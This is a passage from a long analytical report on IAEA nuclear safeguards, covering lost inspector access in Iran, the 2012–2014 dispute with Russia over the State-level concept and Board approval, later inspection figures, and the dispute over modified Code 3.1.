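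The strikes changed where the agency gets its information about Iran. It withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 and has since had no access to the facilities that were hit. In early 2026 it had to rely on commercial satellite images to observe vehicles at the entrances to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, according to a Persian text of the Director General's November 2026 report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published. The agency asked for access and Iran refused. The assurance that most information comes from inspections and the state no longer means much in a country where inspectors can hardly work.

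In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By mid-November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the new round of fighting that began in February. The agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, which before the strikes had included about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or roughly ten significant quantities. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reported that Iran told the agency normal inspections could not resume under the threat of American attack.

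This statement is about missing access and does not depend on anything Israel supplied. But the argument about the old file has continued. In September 2026, Iran's mission complained in a note published by the Iranian news agency Mehr that the IAEA later alters findings on issues it has technically resolved. The Director General replied to a further Iranian note in October, writing that the Board's 2025 and 2026 resolutions concerned undeclared material the IAEA had identified since 2020, not the issues in the 2015 report. That is a reasonable description of the resolutions, but a less complete answer on GOV/2025/25, which revisited Lavisan-Shian at the Board's request.

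### What the record shows about error

Later evidence has supported some outside claims. Inspectors confirmed part of what the exile group said in 2002. They found uranium at all three undeclared locations where they could take useful samples after 2018. South Africa admitted in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons, which fits what Hibbs says Russia had disclosed.

The clearest public case of other governments' information being wrong is the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme by 2002. The IAEA also wrote in 2014 that it had found some third-party information "lacking in credibility", but it gave no examples or numbers.

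The claims about neutron sources and implosion tests in Iran remain unresolved. The agency has adopted them as its own assessment, Iran calls the evidence forged, and no inspector can now take a sample that would settle the matter. The agency does not know whether Iran ever carried out the test with a uranium core that it was apparently preparing at Marivan. It also does not know whether the uranium metal missing from the laboratory's accounts still exists, or whether Iran used it up or mixed it with declared material.

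These cases don't show how often tips are wrong, because a groundless tip becomes widely known if it leads to a Board resolution but leaves no public trace if it ends with a letter. Without exposing any source, the Secretariat could publish how many third-party reports it received each year, how many led to questions, and how many it rejected. It could also commit to showing a state the substance of any claim before including it in an assessment for the Board. Both steps would give governments some way to judge the Secretariat's choices, which is the reasonable part of what Russia asked for. Russia's larger demand was for the Board to take part in those choices and in decisions about the State-level concept as a whole.

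## The dispute of 2012 to 2014 over who must approve a change of method

In its two reports on the State-level concept, in 2013 and 2014, the Secretariat recommended only that the Board of Governors "take note" and did not ask for approval. The safeguards agreements had not changed, and the Secretariat held that their interpretation had not changed either, so it saw nothing to approve. Russia thought that the Board and the General Conference could set the main terms of inspection even if the law stayed the same.

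### How an internal method became a public dispute

Governments had several years' notice of the State-level concept before the dispute began. The term first reached the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2004, the Secretariat's confidential annual report on its inspections. The IAEA later pointed out that this report had announced the plan to extend the concept to all states with CSAs. According to Rockwood, General Conference resolutions from 2006 onward also urged the Secretariat to use State-level approaches.

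Many governments do not seem to have noticed. Mayhew explains that the annual report is long and technical, that one diplomat in a small Vienna mission may cover many subjects, and that diplomats move on every few years. Secretariat officials also caused confusion by speaking for some years of "information-driven" safeguards. They dropped the phrase after 2011 because some governments took it to mean that intelligence would drive inspections.

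In 2010 the Department of Safeguards presented a strategic plan for 2012 to 2023 that included extending the concept to all states. That November, Herman Nackaerts, then head of the department, told a symposium that existing methods were "still very much prescriptive and criteria driven". Mayhew thinks he meant to explain work already under way, but member states thought he was announcing a new practice. The annual report for 2011 strengthened that impression, because it described State-specific factors and State evaluation groups in operational detail and the Secretariat had not consulted the Board about them.

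When the Board discussed that report in June 2012, several members asked how the concept differed from integrated safeguards and which states it already covered. The criticism was much harsher at the General Conference in September, where the Russian delegation accused the Secretariat of taking decisions "behind closed doors" and implementing the Conference's resolutions selectively. Mayhew rejects the charge of secrecy but concedes that the Secretariat had not explained the concept well enough. The Conference then adopted resolution GC(56)/RES/13, which asked the Director General to report to the Board on the concept.

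Amano's 11-page report, GOV/2013/38, came out in August 2013. It was as much political as technical. Before explaining the method, it traced the idea of looking at a state as a whole back to the Board's own decisions of 1991 to 1995, so that a government attacking the concept would seem to be attacking something it had already accepted. This did not win over the whole Board. Many members supported the report in September, but others had a long list of questions, and the Secretariat's answers were sometimes inconsistent. People who were present told Mayhew that one senior official said the State-level concept differed from integrated safeguards while another said they were the same.

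The Board took note of the report and of Amano's statement that he would write a supplement. A few days later the General Conference adopted GC(57)/RES/13, which noted that he would submit the supplement to the Board "for consideration and action". The word "action" gave Russia reason to expect a decision from the Board.

The Secretariat spent the next year consulting. It received written comments from 17 states, including Russia, Brazil, Iran and the United States, and from the European Union. It then held six technical meetings between January and July 2014, as well as 17 meetings with individual governments. At the technical meetings for which the IAEA recorded numbers, 23 delegations spoke on the concept's scope and objectives but only nine on outside information and its security, although Russia complained about outside information more than almost anything else. Fewer governments may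 have shared that concern, or fewer may have wanted to discuss intelligence in front of about 90 other diplomats.

The supplement, GOV/2014/41, followed in August 2014 and was more than 60 pages long. It answered the criticisms subject by subject and repeated its main assurances in almost every chapter. The Board took note of it in September.

### What it means to take note

Rockwood calls "taking note" a neutral term, meaning that the Board acknowledges information without approving or disapproving it. Mayhew writes that taking note of a document usually means the Board has approved it. IAEA usage supports both readings. In June 1995 the Board took note of the Director General's plan to use the Part 1 measures of Programme 93+2, and Mayhew describes that decision as approval. In March 2002 it took note of the framework for integrated safeguards, and an IAEA web page about the decision used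 the word "approval" in its title.

However, the 2002 decision went further than those of 2013 and 2014, because the Board also asked the Director General to proceed with integrated safeguards as more additional protocols came into force. The recommended decisions on the State-level concept included no such request. They covered only the Secretariat's explanations and, in 2014, its intention to keep the Board informed.

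Supporters of the concept could therefore say that the Board had read a detailed plan and let it go ahead when it could have stopped it, while critics could say that no government had endorsed it. Taking note is good evidence that the Board knew what the Secretariat was doing and tolerated it, but weak evidence that its members thought it lawful or wise. Their tolerance was enough if the Secretariat was right that it didn't need approval.

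Russia held that the Board had not approved the document by taking note of it, which implied that the Board had not approved the assurances in it either. Russia recognised this and tried to have the assurances copied into a General Conference resolution.

Russia could also have proposed a formal decision in the Board, which settles most questions by simple majority. But many members supported the Secretariat, so it would probably have lost. The Secretariat also had a reason to avoid a vote, since a narrow win would have put on record that a large minority of governments rejected the way it planned inspections.

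### Who controls the method

The legal argument in GOV/2014/41 is that the Board has already authorised the Director General to implement each agreement, so he can change the method without a new decision as long as inspectors stay within the agreement. Mayhew agrees that a technical change of this kind, unlike the Model Additional Protocol, did not need the Board's approval.

Berdennikov accepted that the Board had given the Director General this authority, but he called it a "false impression" that implementation was therefore the Secretariat's exclusive responsibility. He argued that nothing limited the right of the policy-making organs to set the "core parameters" of implementation. They had done so in the past, and he thought doing so was especially important now that the Secretariat was writing a separate plan for each state.

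He was right about the Board. Article VII of the Statute puts the Director General under the authority and control of the Board. A body that delegates a task can normally still give instructions about it. Within the limits of the agreements, the Board could have set a minimum number of inspections for every power reactor or required the Secretariat to publish its coverage goals. His case is weaker for the General Conference, which can discuss any matter and make recommendations but has no comparable control over the Director General.

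Although the Board could give the Secretariat instructions, the Director General could go on using his existing authority until it did. So the Secretariat was right that it needed no approval, and Russia was right that the Board could impose conditions. In practice, they disagreed about who had to win over the Board. If the Secretariat needed approval, a divided Board would block the concept; otherwise, the concept would proceed.

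Berdennikov's argument is stronger than the legal objections to the concept in one respect, because it does not depend on showing that the Secretariat had reinterpreted anything. A government could believe every assurance about rights and obligations and still want a say in a method that would determine how often inspectors came. The Secretariat repeatedly said that the law had not changed, but this did not address whether governments should have that say.

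The Board also has an institutional reason to take an interest. Mayhew, citing a 2015 article by the legal scholar Tom Coppen, writes that the new approach depended partly on a change of culture within the agency, which some staff found easier than others. The Board will miss such a change if it looks only at legal texts. But deciding more of the detail gives its members more room to protect themselves and their allies.

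### The negotiation of September 2014

The committee that drafts General Conference resolutions discussed the subject on 24 September 2014, and the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015) summarises what each delegation said. Russia proposed 16 new paragraphs and rewrote another. Its delegate said that all countries had already fully subscribed to the principles in them, and that many came from the Secretariat's own document.

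That was true of several, including the sentence on rights and obligations, but at least three of the proposals would have changed the Secretariat's position:

- GOV/2014/41 describes material accountancy as the primary basis for concluding that a state has not diverted *declared* material. Russia's text made it the primary basis for "drawing conclusions" in general. Accountancy cannot find material that a state never declared, so this would have weakened the case for looking for it. Canada proposed restoring the missing words, and the Secretariat preferred Canada's version.
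- The Secretariat had said that its *aim* was not to shift inspection effort from one group of states to another. Russia wanted a statement that the reform should not *lead* to such a shift, which would have limited its results as well as its purpose.
- Russia said that if the Secretariat could not settle a question with a state that had no AP, it could not intensify safeguards there and had to go to the Board. In 2013 the IAEA had written that it might increase its activities in such a case, within the limits of the CSA.

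Rockwood had complained earlier that year that the critics were the ones reinterpreting the agreements. The proposals on accountancy and on states without an AP partly support her complaint, since Russia was presenting new restrictions as principles that everyone already accepted.

Brazil noted that two paragraphs of the draft resolution stressed the duties of states, and it wanted another to say that the Secretariat must act in strict accordance with each state's agreement. It also proposed listing eight assurances, one of them that safeguards-relevant information meant information relevant to the safeguards *agreement*. Brazil wanted the results of further work to go to the Board for "consideration", whereas Russia had asked for "consideration and action". Algeria supported Brazil's proposed paragraph. Argentina said the Russian proposals might help with its remaining technical and legal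 concerns. Egypt found the Secretariat's offer of further dialogue too vague.

None of these four had an AP in force. They were also subject to the inspections in question, while Russia mostly was not, so they had a direct interest in keeping the concept from bringing in the protocol's measures by another route. South Africa, which had an AP, was more satisfied. It wanted to be able to refer back to GOV/2014/41 if the Secretariat's later conduct did not match it. Iran had sent written comments the previous year but did not speak in this session.

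The supporters, too, objected for more than one reason. The United States said that Russia was going well beyond what the Board had discussed, especially by asking for a new report by a fixed date and for the Secretariat to defend its information in the Board. Australia thought the Brazilian paragraph implied that the agency would otherwise exceed its rights. South Korea had a similar complaint about Russia's request for the Secretariat to consult states "properly". Spain objected that Russia had quoted selectively, mentioning the plan to update the approaches for 53 states but not the plan to write new ones for others. Sweden worried about polarising the discussion further. The European Union had submitted joint written comments, but its members spoke for themselves in this session.

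A compromise was possible because several of these delegations were willing to refer to the assurances, and Australia said it might accept any Russian proposal that matched the Secretariat's document. The Conference adopted resolution GC(58)/RES/14 by consensus. According to Berdennikov, the resolution stressed the assurances, welcomed further dialogue and told the Secretariat to keep the Board informed. Russia did not get its complete list of objective factors or an open debate in the Board on the Secretariat's information, and a month later Berdennikov was still asking for both.

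### Explanations of Russia's motives

Russia had supported earlier efforts to strengthen safeguards, so its opposition surprised many. Hibbs points to a July 2012 speech in which President Vladimir Putin told Russian ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously and mentioned Libya, Syria and Iran's nuclear programme. Hibbs adds that senior staff from US government laboratories and agencies had done much to guide the development of safeguards. Some Russian experts saw this as another example of the West disregarding Russia after the Cold War.

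The speech may explain why Russia became so aggressive that September, but it cannot explain the questions that Board members had already asked in June. Hibbs also reports that participants found Russia constructive in technical meetings, which it would have had little reason to be if it only wanted to obstruct the concept.

Anton Khlopkov, who directs CENESS in Moscow, offered another explanation on a Carnegie Endowment conference panel, published as *The Politics of Safeguards* (Grossi, Khlopkov and Rockwood, 2015). He stressed that he had never worked for the Russian government. He thought two events before the 2012 General Conference had alarmed Moscow: the agency's November 2011 report on possible weapons work in Iran, and the no-fly zone over Libya. They had made it fear that other countries would misuse decisions by international organisations, and that the IAEA could become a means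 of political pressure. He did not think Russia opposed the concept in general.

Mayhew's interviews also suggest this. In June 2011 the Board had found Syria in non-compliance, largely on the basis of US intelligence, and the case made some members aware of, or uncomfortable with, how the agency used such information.

Rockwood was harsher, telling the same audience that some of the challenges to the agency's authority "aren't good faith" and calling the suggestion that the concept was a back door to the AP a "mischief question". She also said that member states had every right to understand how the Secretariat used its judgement, and that the Secretariat had learned to be more forthcoming. Rafael Grossi, who chaired the panel as Argentina's governor on the Board and became Director General in 2019, described the concept as "still work in progress".

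Khlopkov's explanation fits Russia's demands best. The conditions Berdennikov was still pressing for in October mostly concerned outside information and the Board's control over how the Secretariat used it, as one would expect from a government worried about another Iran report. Bad faith is harder to rule out, but it does not explain why Brazil, Argentina and Egypt also wanted assurances.

### What the critics obtained

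The table lists the main assurances from 2014, what gives each one force, and what a government would need in order to show that the Secretariat had broken it.

| Assurance | What gives it force | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No new rights or obligations | The safeguards agreement itself | A demand that no clause of the agreement supports |
| No "modification in the interpretation of existing rights and obligations" | The Director General's word and the 2014 resolution | A record of an earlier interpretation that differs from the present one |
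| No substitute for an AP | The state's right to refuse a protocol | A demand for AP access or declarations in a state without one |
| Path analysis covers nuclear material and leaves out weapons design | The Director General's word | The internal analysis, which governments do not see |
| The state's agreement on practical arrangements for field measures | The subsidiary arrangements, once the two sides agree on them; until then, the 2014 resolution | A new field measure without agreed arrangements |
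| No aim of shifting effort between groups of states | The Director General's word | Internal records of the aim; inspection figures for each group would show only the result |

The assurances about new obligations and the Additional Protocol were the firmest, but they gave the critics the least, because an agreement binds the agency whatever the Director General says. They were still useful because a diplomat who objects to an inspector's request can quote a clear sentence from the Secretariat instead of arguing about the drafting of INFCIRC/153.

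The assurance about interpretation is much harder to enforce, because nobody attached a list of the existing interpretations to it. If the Secretariat asks a state for access it has not requested there before, the state might say the Secretariat has changed its reading of a clause, and the Secretariat might reply that it is using a right it always had. Unless an earlier document explains how the Secretariat understood the clause, the state can prove only that the practice is new. A published list of the Secretariat's interpretations as of 2014 would have helped the critics more than the promise not to change them.

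The limit on path analysis may have been a real concession. Mayhew quotes an earlier account in which such analysis was also meant to identify pathways to "subsequent weaponization". Berdennikov welcomed the narrower version because he feared that the Secretariat might otherwise help spread knowledge of how to make a weapon. Governments could check that the Secretariat kept to the limit only if someone leaked an analysis or an official's question revealed what one contained.

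The clearest gain was the text on practical arrangements. Russia had worried that consultations with a state would turn into briefings at which officials announced what they had already decided. GOV/2014/41 said that the state and the agency "normally" dealt with practical arrangements in documents that the state agreed to. Paragraph 25 of the resolution says that a State-level approach requires the state's agreement on these arrangements if they are not already in place. This lets a government negotiate, for example, how an unannounced inspector gets through the gate and who escorts him. The government gets no say in the coverage goals, though it could delay a new measure for some time by refusing every practical proposal.

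It is unclear how far the Board endorses the assurances. South Africa said that the chairman's conclusions from the September 2014 Board meeting reflected them. Rockwood had argued that a chairman's summary can be a formal decision of the Board, and a critic could argue from this that the assurances bind the Secretariat. One could reply that a chairman does not turn the Director General's promises into rules by recording them. But the Board controls the Director General, so it could make any of the assurances binding on him by instructing him to follow it.

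### Formal routes for a dispute over interpretation

A state that thinks the agency has misread its agreement may request consultations under paragraph 20 of INFCIRC/153, which lets either side raise any question about the agreement's interpretation or application. Under paragraph 21, the state may also ask the Board to consider the question and may take part in the discussion.

If negotiation fails, paragraph 22 allows either side to demand arbitration. The state and the agency each name one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. If one side has not named an arbitrator within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. A decision needs the votes of two arbitrators and binds both sides.

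Consultations are routine and mostly confidential, so it is hard to say how often a state has relied on paragraph 20. Governments can also argue about interpretation in the Board without citing paragraph 21. There is no public record of any state, including the critics of the State-level concept, taking the agency to arbitration over a CSA.

Arbitration did not suit their complaint because a tribunal hears a dispute about one agreement. Russia therefore could not have brought a case about inspections in Brazil. Brazil itself would have needed a specific disagreement with the agency, and in 2014 the Secretariat had not yet applied a tailor-made plan there. Paragraph 22 also excludes disputes over a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted material, which is the kind of decision a government would most want to contest.

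A tribunal under a CSA also could not easily decide whether the Director General needed the Board's approval, because that question concerns the Statute. Under Article XVII, unsettled disputes about the Statute go to the International Court of Justice. The Board or the General Conference can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. Neither asked for one on the State-level concept. A ruling would have come from judges who neither carry out inspections nor undergo them, but it might have left one side with much less than it could claim from an ambiguous resolution.

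The critics settled for regular reports. The 2014 resolution asked the Director General to report to the General Conference in 2015, and Berdennikov expected the report to include a "substantial chapter" on how the concept was working in the states under integrated safeguards.

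## What the Secretariat did with the concept after 2014

After 2014 the Secretariat wrote State-level approaches for many more states. It reported that the number of inspections hardly changed, but this does not show whether its discretion grew, as the critics had predicted, because it could move inspections from one place to another without adding any. The individual approaches are confidential, and almost all the figures come from the Secretariat.

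### Which states received plans

In 2014 the Secretariat had tailor-made plans for 53 states. By the end of 2018 it had plans for 130 states with CSAs, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in all such states, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). It also had a plan for one nuclear-weapon state, bringing the total to 131. The table compares the number of plans reported to the General Conference for June 2018 with the size of each group at the end of that year.

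| Type of state | States with a plan, June 2018 | States in the group, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| CSA, AP and broader conclusion | 67 | 70 |
| CSA and AP, no broader conclusion | 34 | 59 |
| CSA only | 29 | 45 |
| Voluntary offer agreement | 1 | 5 |
| Item-specific agreement | 0 | 3 |

Most of the new plans were for countries with little to inspect. Of the 77 additional states with CSAs, only 14 had the broader conclusion. The other 63 belonged to groups that had held about 4 per cent of all safeguarded material in 2014.

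This is clearest among the states without an AP. Of the 29 that had plans, 28 had small quantities protocols. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Algeria, the states without an AP that had criticized the concept in 2014, all had nuclear reactors and therefore no small quantities protocol. At most one of the four can have had a plan by mid-2018, so the Secretariat had barely begun to use the concept where its critics thought it most dangerous.

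Even without a State-level approach, inspectors could still change their methods in those countries. In the year to June 2018, for example, the Secretariat worked on a scheme of short-notice random inspections for a conversion plant in Argentina. The scheme did not need an AP, because paragraph 84 of the model CSA already allows some routine inspections without notice.

The IAEA's 2025 report to the General Conference counted only the plans that followed the revised procedure, and gave no new total for all states. It mentioned new plans for three states with the broader conclusion. If the Secretariat has not withdrawn any plans since 2018, at least 133 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements (CSAs) now have a plan.

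### The 2018 review

GOV/2018/20, a separate report to the Board, came three years after the account that Berdennikov had expected. It responded to General Conference resolutions of 2016 and 2017, and covered experience and lessons from updating and using State-level approaches in states under integrated safeguards.

The Secretariat prepared governments for this report much better than it had in 2012. It described its initial lessons at an informal briefing in November 2017, explained in March 2018 how it wrote the plans, and discussed the lessons again at a technical meeting in April, before the Director General released the report. Diplomats who had missed the subject in the annual safeguards report had several chances to ask about it.

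Limiting the review to states under integrated safeguards made some sense, because the Secretariat could compare their new plans with older ones. But it left out the 63 states that had received plans without having the broader conclusion. So the review could not show how the method worked where the Secretariat was still looking for undeclared activities or lacked the tools of an additional protocol.

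The most visible result of the early experience was the consistency project that began the following year. The IAEA wrote in 2025 that it had started the project "based on the experience gained during implementation". Its groups had probably been producing inconsistent path analyses, since it spent four years standardising them. This supports Bytchkov and Cooley's concern about inconsistent estimates, although it does not show that anyone deliberately treated a country unfairly.

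Russia evidently did not accept the review as the full account it wanted, since it was still asking for one in 2026.

### What the revised procedure changed

By the end of 2023 the Secretariat had used the refined method to write or update plans for 30 states. In the year to June 2025 it added 15, bringing the total to 45, or three-fifths of the 75 states with the broader conclusion. The IAEA reported that the expected average number of field activities per year stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. A few states needed a limited increase to meet the performance targets.

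These results are reassuring about the overall burden on states, but less so about the Secretariat's discretion. The Secretariat acknowledged that it had to keep the work within its existing resources. With a fixed budget, it could not have increased inspections much in most countries, however freely it interpreted its powers, so the budget alone could explain the flat total.

The figures are also averages of planned activities. A plant with one certain inspection a year and an even chance of a second has an average of one and a half. The Secretariat wants to make more use of such randomised schemes, so a government's average could fall while inspections become harder for it to predict. The averages also do not show how long visits last or how many items inspectors measure.

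The IAEA mentioned "shifts in the focus of safeguards activities within a State", which could matter more than the totals. If inspectors drop two visits a year to a power reactor and add one to a laboratory with hot cells, the state's total falls by one, but the laboratory is inspected more often. This may be an excellent use of the inspectors' time, but it is also the sort of decision that the critics said the Secretariat would make on its own.

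The few states that received more inspections would provide the best test of whether politics affects the plans, but the IAEA did not name them or say how many there were. It could report how many were inspected more because they had a shorter path to a weapon, and how many because they held sensitive material, without revealing any country's plan. If most of the increases were due to sensitive material that the states themselves had declared, there would be much less reason to suspect politics.

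The revised procedure reduced the freedom of the individual State evaluation groups, but the Department of Safeguards set the new standards itself, so discretion moved from the groups to the department's managers. The Secretariat declared the procedure "fully consistent" with its reports of 2013 and 2014 and repeated that it involved no change in the interpretation of rights and obligations. The Secretariat therefore still decided for itself whether it was keeping its earlier promises.

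### Inspection effort and the amount of material

The annual report for 2018 gives comparable figures for two years, so inspection effort can be measured against the amount of material. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other rows. A design information verification checks that a plant matches its declared design.

| | 2017 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material under safeguards, in significant quantities | 208,889 | 212,814 | +1.9% |
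| Inspections | 2,102 | 2,195 | +4.4% |
| Design information verifications | 601 | 633 | +5.3% |
| Complementary accesses | 140 | 183 | +30.7% |
| Calendar-days in the field | 13,744 | 13,611.5 | −1.0% |
| Activities per 1,000 significant quantities | 13.6 | 14.1 | +4.0% |
| Days per 1,000 significant quantities | 65.8 | 64.0 | −2.8% |

Inspectors made more visits in 2018 but spent slightly fewer days in the field, so the average fell from 4.8 days per activity to 4.5. Because the IAEA counts travel and rest as days in the field, the drop may have come from better travel planning as well as shorter inspections. Complementary access grew fastest, by 43 visits. An Additional Protocol entitles inspectors to these visits, so the increase is not evidence that they exceeded their rights. Two years are also too few to show a trend.

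Xinhua reported that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025. The three kinds of activity in the table add up to 3,011 for 2018. If the two counts cover the same activities, the total was about the same in both years, and any growth in the stock of material would have reduced the number of activities per unit of material.

The ratio could fall without safeguards becoming weaker. In the illustrative pond of 400 spent fuel assemblies, inspectors had to examine 118 for a 50 per cent chance of detection. If the operator adds 20 assemblies, they have to examine 123, which they can probably do on the same visit. Visits per assembly then fall by about 5 per cent, while the chance of detection stays the same. Spent fuel accumulates at power reactors every year, so the ratio would tend to fall under the old criteria too. The count of days in the field also excludes work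 in Vienna, such as studying satellite images, which is supposed to make up for some of the visits.

Totals are even less useful for judging fairness. The Secretariat could cancel one inspection in each of 40 states, add 20 in each of two others, and report the same total as before, even though the two governments would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

Member states receive more information than the public. For the 2018 report, the Secretariat asked the Board to release only the safeguards statement and its background section to the public. The full report, which the IAEA marked for official use only, includes an appendix of safeguards activities by group and by state, and a section estimating costs by state. With several years of such reports, a diplomat could find countries where the agency's work had grown unusually fast and ask the Secretariat why. This is a real check on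 arbitrary treatment, which the critics tended to overlook. But the reports cannot replace the plans themselves, because two states with the same number of inspections may have very different paths to a weapon.

### The General Conference's resolutions

The 2014 compromise lasted in the General Conference for about ten years. According to the IAEA's summaries, the 2017 and 2024 resolutions both welcomed the Secretariat's 2014 clarifications and noted that it intended to keep the Board informed. Welcoming a clarification is more favourable than taking note of it, but it does not mean approving the method.

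The IAEA's published text of the 2024 resolution, GC(68)/RES/12, is dated 19 September 2024. It is less clear whether the Conference passed a successor in 2025. The IAEA's list of documents from the 2025 session shows 16 resolutions but gives the subjects of only 15. None of those 15 is the usual resolution on strengthening safeguards in general, though three concern safeguards in North Korea, the Middle East and Ukraine.

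In 2026 the Conference did not agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, including the one on safeguards, according to Russia's mission in Vienna (reported by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). The mission said that such resolutions had allowed member states to set the direction of the Secretariat's work, and hoped that delegations would repair the situation together. It did not explain why the negotiations had failed.

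The deadlock may hurt the critics more than the Secretariat. The critics had settled for regular reports in 2014, and the General Conference requested its yearly safeguards report through its resolutions. The 2025 report, which included the figures on the revised procedure, answered a request in the 2024 resolution. Without a new resolution, the Director General has no new request for such a report, although he can still report voluntarily and the Board still receives its own annual report. The Secretariat can keep writing State-level approaches without a resolution because it never claimed that its authority to do so came from the General Conference.

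### Russia's position in 2025 and 2026

Russia's main demand has not changed since 2014. *Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at a 2025 preparatory meeting for the NPT Review Conference, says that Russia still expects a comprehensive report on the concept. Russia wants the report to set out all the parameters of the reform, the procedure for applying the new approaches, and the rights and obligations of the Secretariat and member states, and to go to the Board for "consideration and approval".

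The Delegation of the Russian Federation (2026) repeated the demand at the Review Conference on 5 May 2026, this time asking for the Board's "consideration and decision". It said the use of State-level approaches would remain "merely an experiment conducted by the Secretariat and interested States" until the agency's leadership submitted such a report. Read literally, this means the experiment would end when the report reached the Board, even if the Board then rejected it. Russia presumably wants a decision as well, but its statement ties the status of the approaches only to the report's submission.

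The delegation also said that the agency could base its conclusions only on information that the Secretariat was ready to defend as credible in an open debate. Berdennikov had asked for nearly the same thing in 2014. The argument had become more urgent for Russia by 2026. Its statement opened with the American and Israeli attacks on Iran and called non-proliferation a pretext for them.

Russia supported some safeguards measures in the same statement. It urged countries with the original small quantities protocol to adopt the revised text, which would give inspectors more to do in those countries. It recognised the importance of the AP but insisted that states remain free to refuse it.

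Neither statement named a country in which the Secretariat had used a State-level approach to demand something outside the safeguards agreement. A government that received such a demand would know about it and have strong reason to complain, so the lack of an example after more than ten years is fairly good evidence that such demands are rare. The lack of an example is much weaker evidence that the Secretariat sets its targets fairly, because a state sees only the additional inspections if its target is unjustifiably high and has no reason to object if it is unjustifiably low.

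The Secretariat uses the method in well over a hundred countries, so "experiment" is a poor description of it. The Secretariat intends to write a plan for every state with a safeguards agreement, whether or not the state is interested. The Board has never formally decided on the concept, as Russia says, but it could have stopped the concept after any of three reports.

The Secretariat still holds that it does not need the Board to approve its standards. In 2025 the IAEA argued that coverage goals based on a state's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the safeguards conclusion about it allowed the Secretariat to "differentiate between States without discrimination". For supporters of the concept, the revised procedure strengthens this argument because it applies the same departmental standards to every state in the group and helps reviewers notice when one country's plan departs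 from them. This answers the charge of arbitrariness better than the 2014 assurances did, but it does not meet Russia's demand that the Board approve the standards.

Russian experts have helped to write some of them through their work on the model undeclared facility. The IAEA also lists Brazil, another critic in 2014, as a contributor. Kondratenkov himself said that Russia had contributed money and expertise to the agency's work to make verification more efficient, though he did not mention this project.

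Russia's contribution makes it harder to present the concept as the work of the Secretariat and a few other governments, even though Russia had its own reasons to want a narrower idea of what counts as a nuclear capability. Helping with a technical standard also does not mean accepting the Secretariat's right to adopt it alone. The Secretariat has not yet assessed whether to use the revised procedure in states with voluntary offer agreements, such as Russia, so Russian experts have so far helped it plan inspections only in other countries.

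## Other disputes over what safeguards agreements mean

Russia presented the State-level concept as a departure from the way the IAEA had always changed safeguards. Three narrower disputes help test that claim. They concern when a state must report a new nuclear plant, what the agency can conclude about a country it has no right to inspect, and which checks apply to nuclear fuel in a submarine. In each case the disputed text is only a few lines long, so the Secretariat's additions are easier to see.

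### When to report a new plant

Paragraph 42 of INFCIRC/153 requires a state to send the agency design information on a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" into it. The state and the agency set the deadline in Code 3.1 of their subsidiary arrangements. In the 1970s the standard deadline was 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material.

Iraq had built large plants without breaking this rule, and in February 1992 the Board accepted a stricter one that the Secretariat had proposed. Under modified Code 3.1, a state reports a facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorises construction, and sends more detail as the design develops. Under the old code, if a government needed five years to get an enrichment plant ready for uranium, inspectors might not hear about the plant for the first four and a half.

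The accepted meaning of "as early as possible" in paragraph 42 changed while the wording stayed the same, so this was a reinterpretation. The Board could not impose it, because under paragraph 39 the agency and the state must both agree to change the subsidiary arrangements. The Secretariat therefore had to ask each government separately. Iran did not accept the change until February 2003, the month inspectors first visited its unreported enrichment plant at Natanz.

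In March 2007, days after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the agency that it was suspending modified Code 3.1 and returning to the 180-day rule. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified code. The Secretariat answered that neither side could change the arrangements alone, and that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending them. The Secretariat had the better argument, because a government cannot normally cite its domestic procedures to get out of an international commitment, and Iran had accepted the code for four years without ratification.

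It is less clear how serious the breach was. In March 2009 the agency's legal adviser told the Board that Iran was acting inconsistently with its subsidiary arrangements. But he found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because paragraph 42 is broadly worded and the agency had treated the 180-day rule as sufficient for about two decades. Joyner also argues from past practice about undeclared material, and here the Secretariat's own lawyer accepted that kind of argument. Western governments have been less cautious. In a joint statement to the Board, France, Germany, the UK and the United States called Iran's failure to apply the code "contrary to its NPT Safeguards Agreement" (British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

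The difference between the two codes mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007, after the suspension, to build the plant and was reporting it well before the 180-day deadline. The Secretariat held that the modified code had never stopped applying and that the report was therefore late. It also had information that design work had begun in 2006, when even Iran accepted that the modified code was in force.

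Iran applied the code again from January 2016 under its nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. The latest problem is an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the Israeli strikes began. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), in November 2026 the agency still did not have the plant's plans, and did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material. Under the modified code, Iran should have sent preliminary plans when it decided to build. Under the 180-day rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the plans are late, because they do not know when the plant was due to receive uranium.

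In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand design information and complete inventories from Iran, as Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026) reported. By then the argument about suspension had spread from one code to the whole safeguards agreement. In July 2025 Iran's president had signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi, the Director General, responded that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to the text of his November 2026 report on Tabnak.

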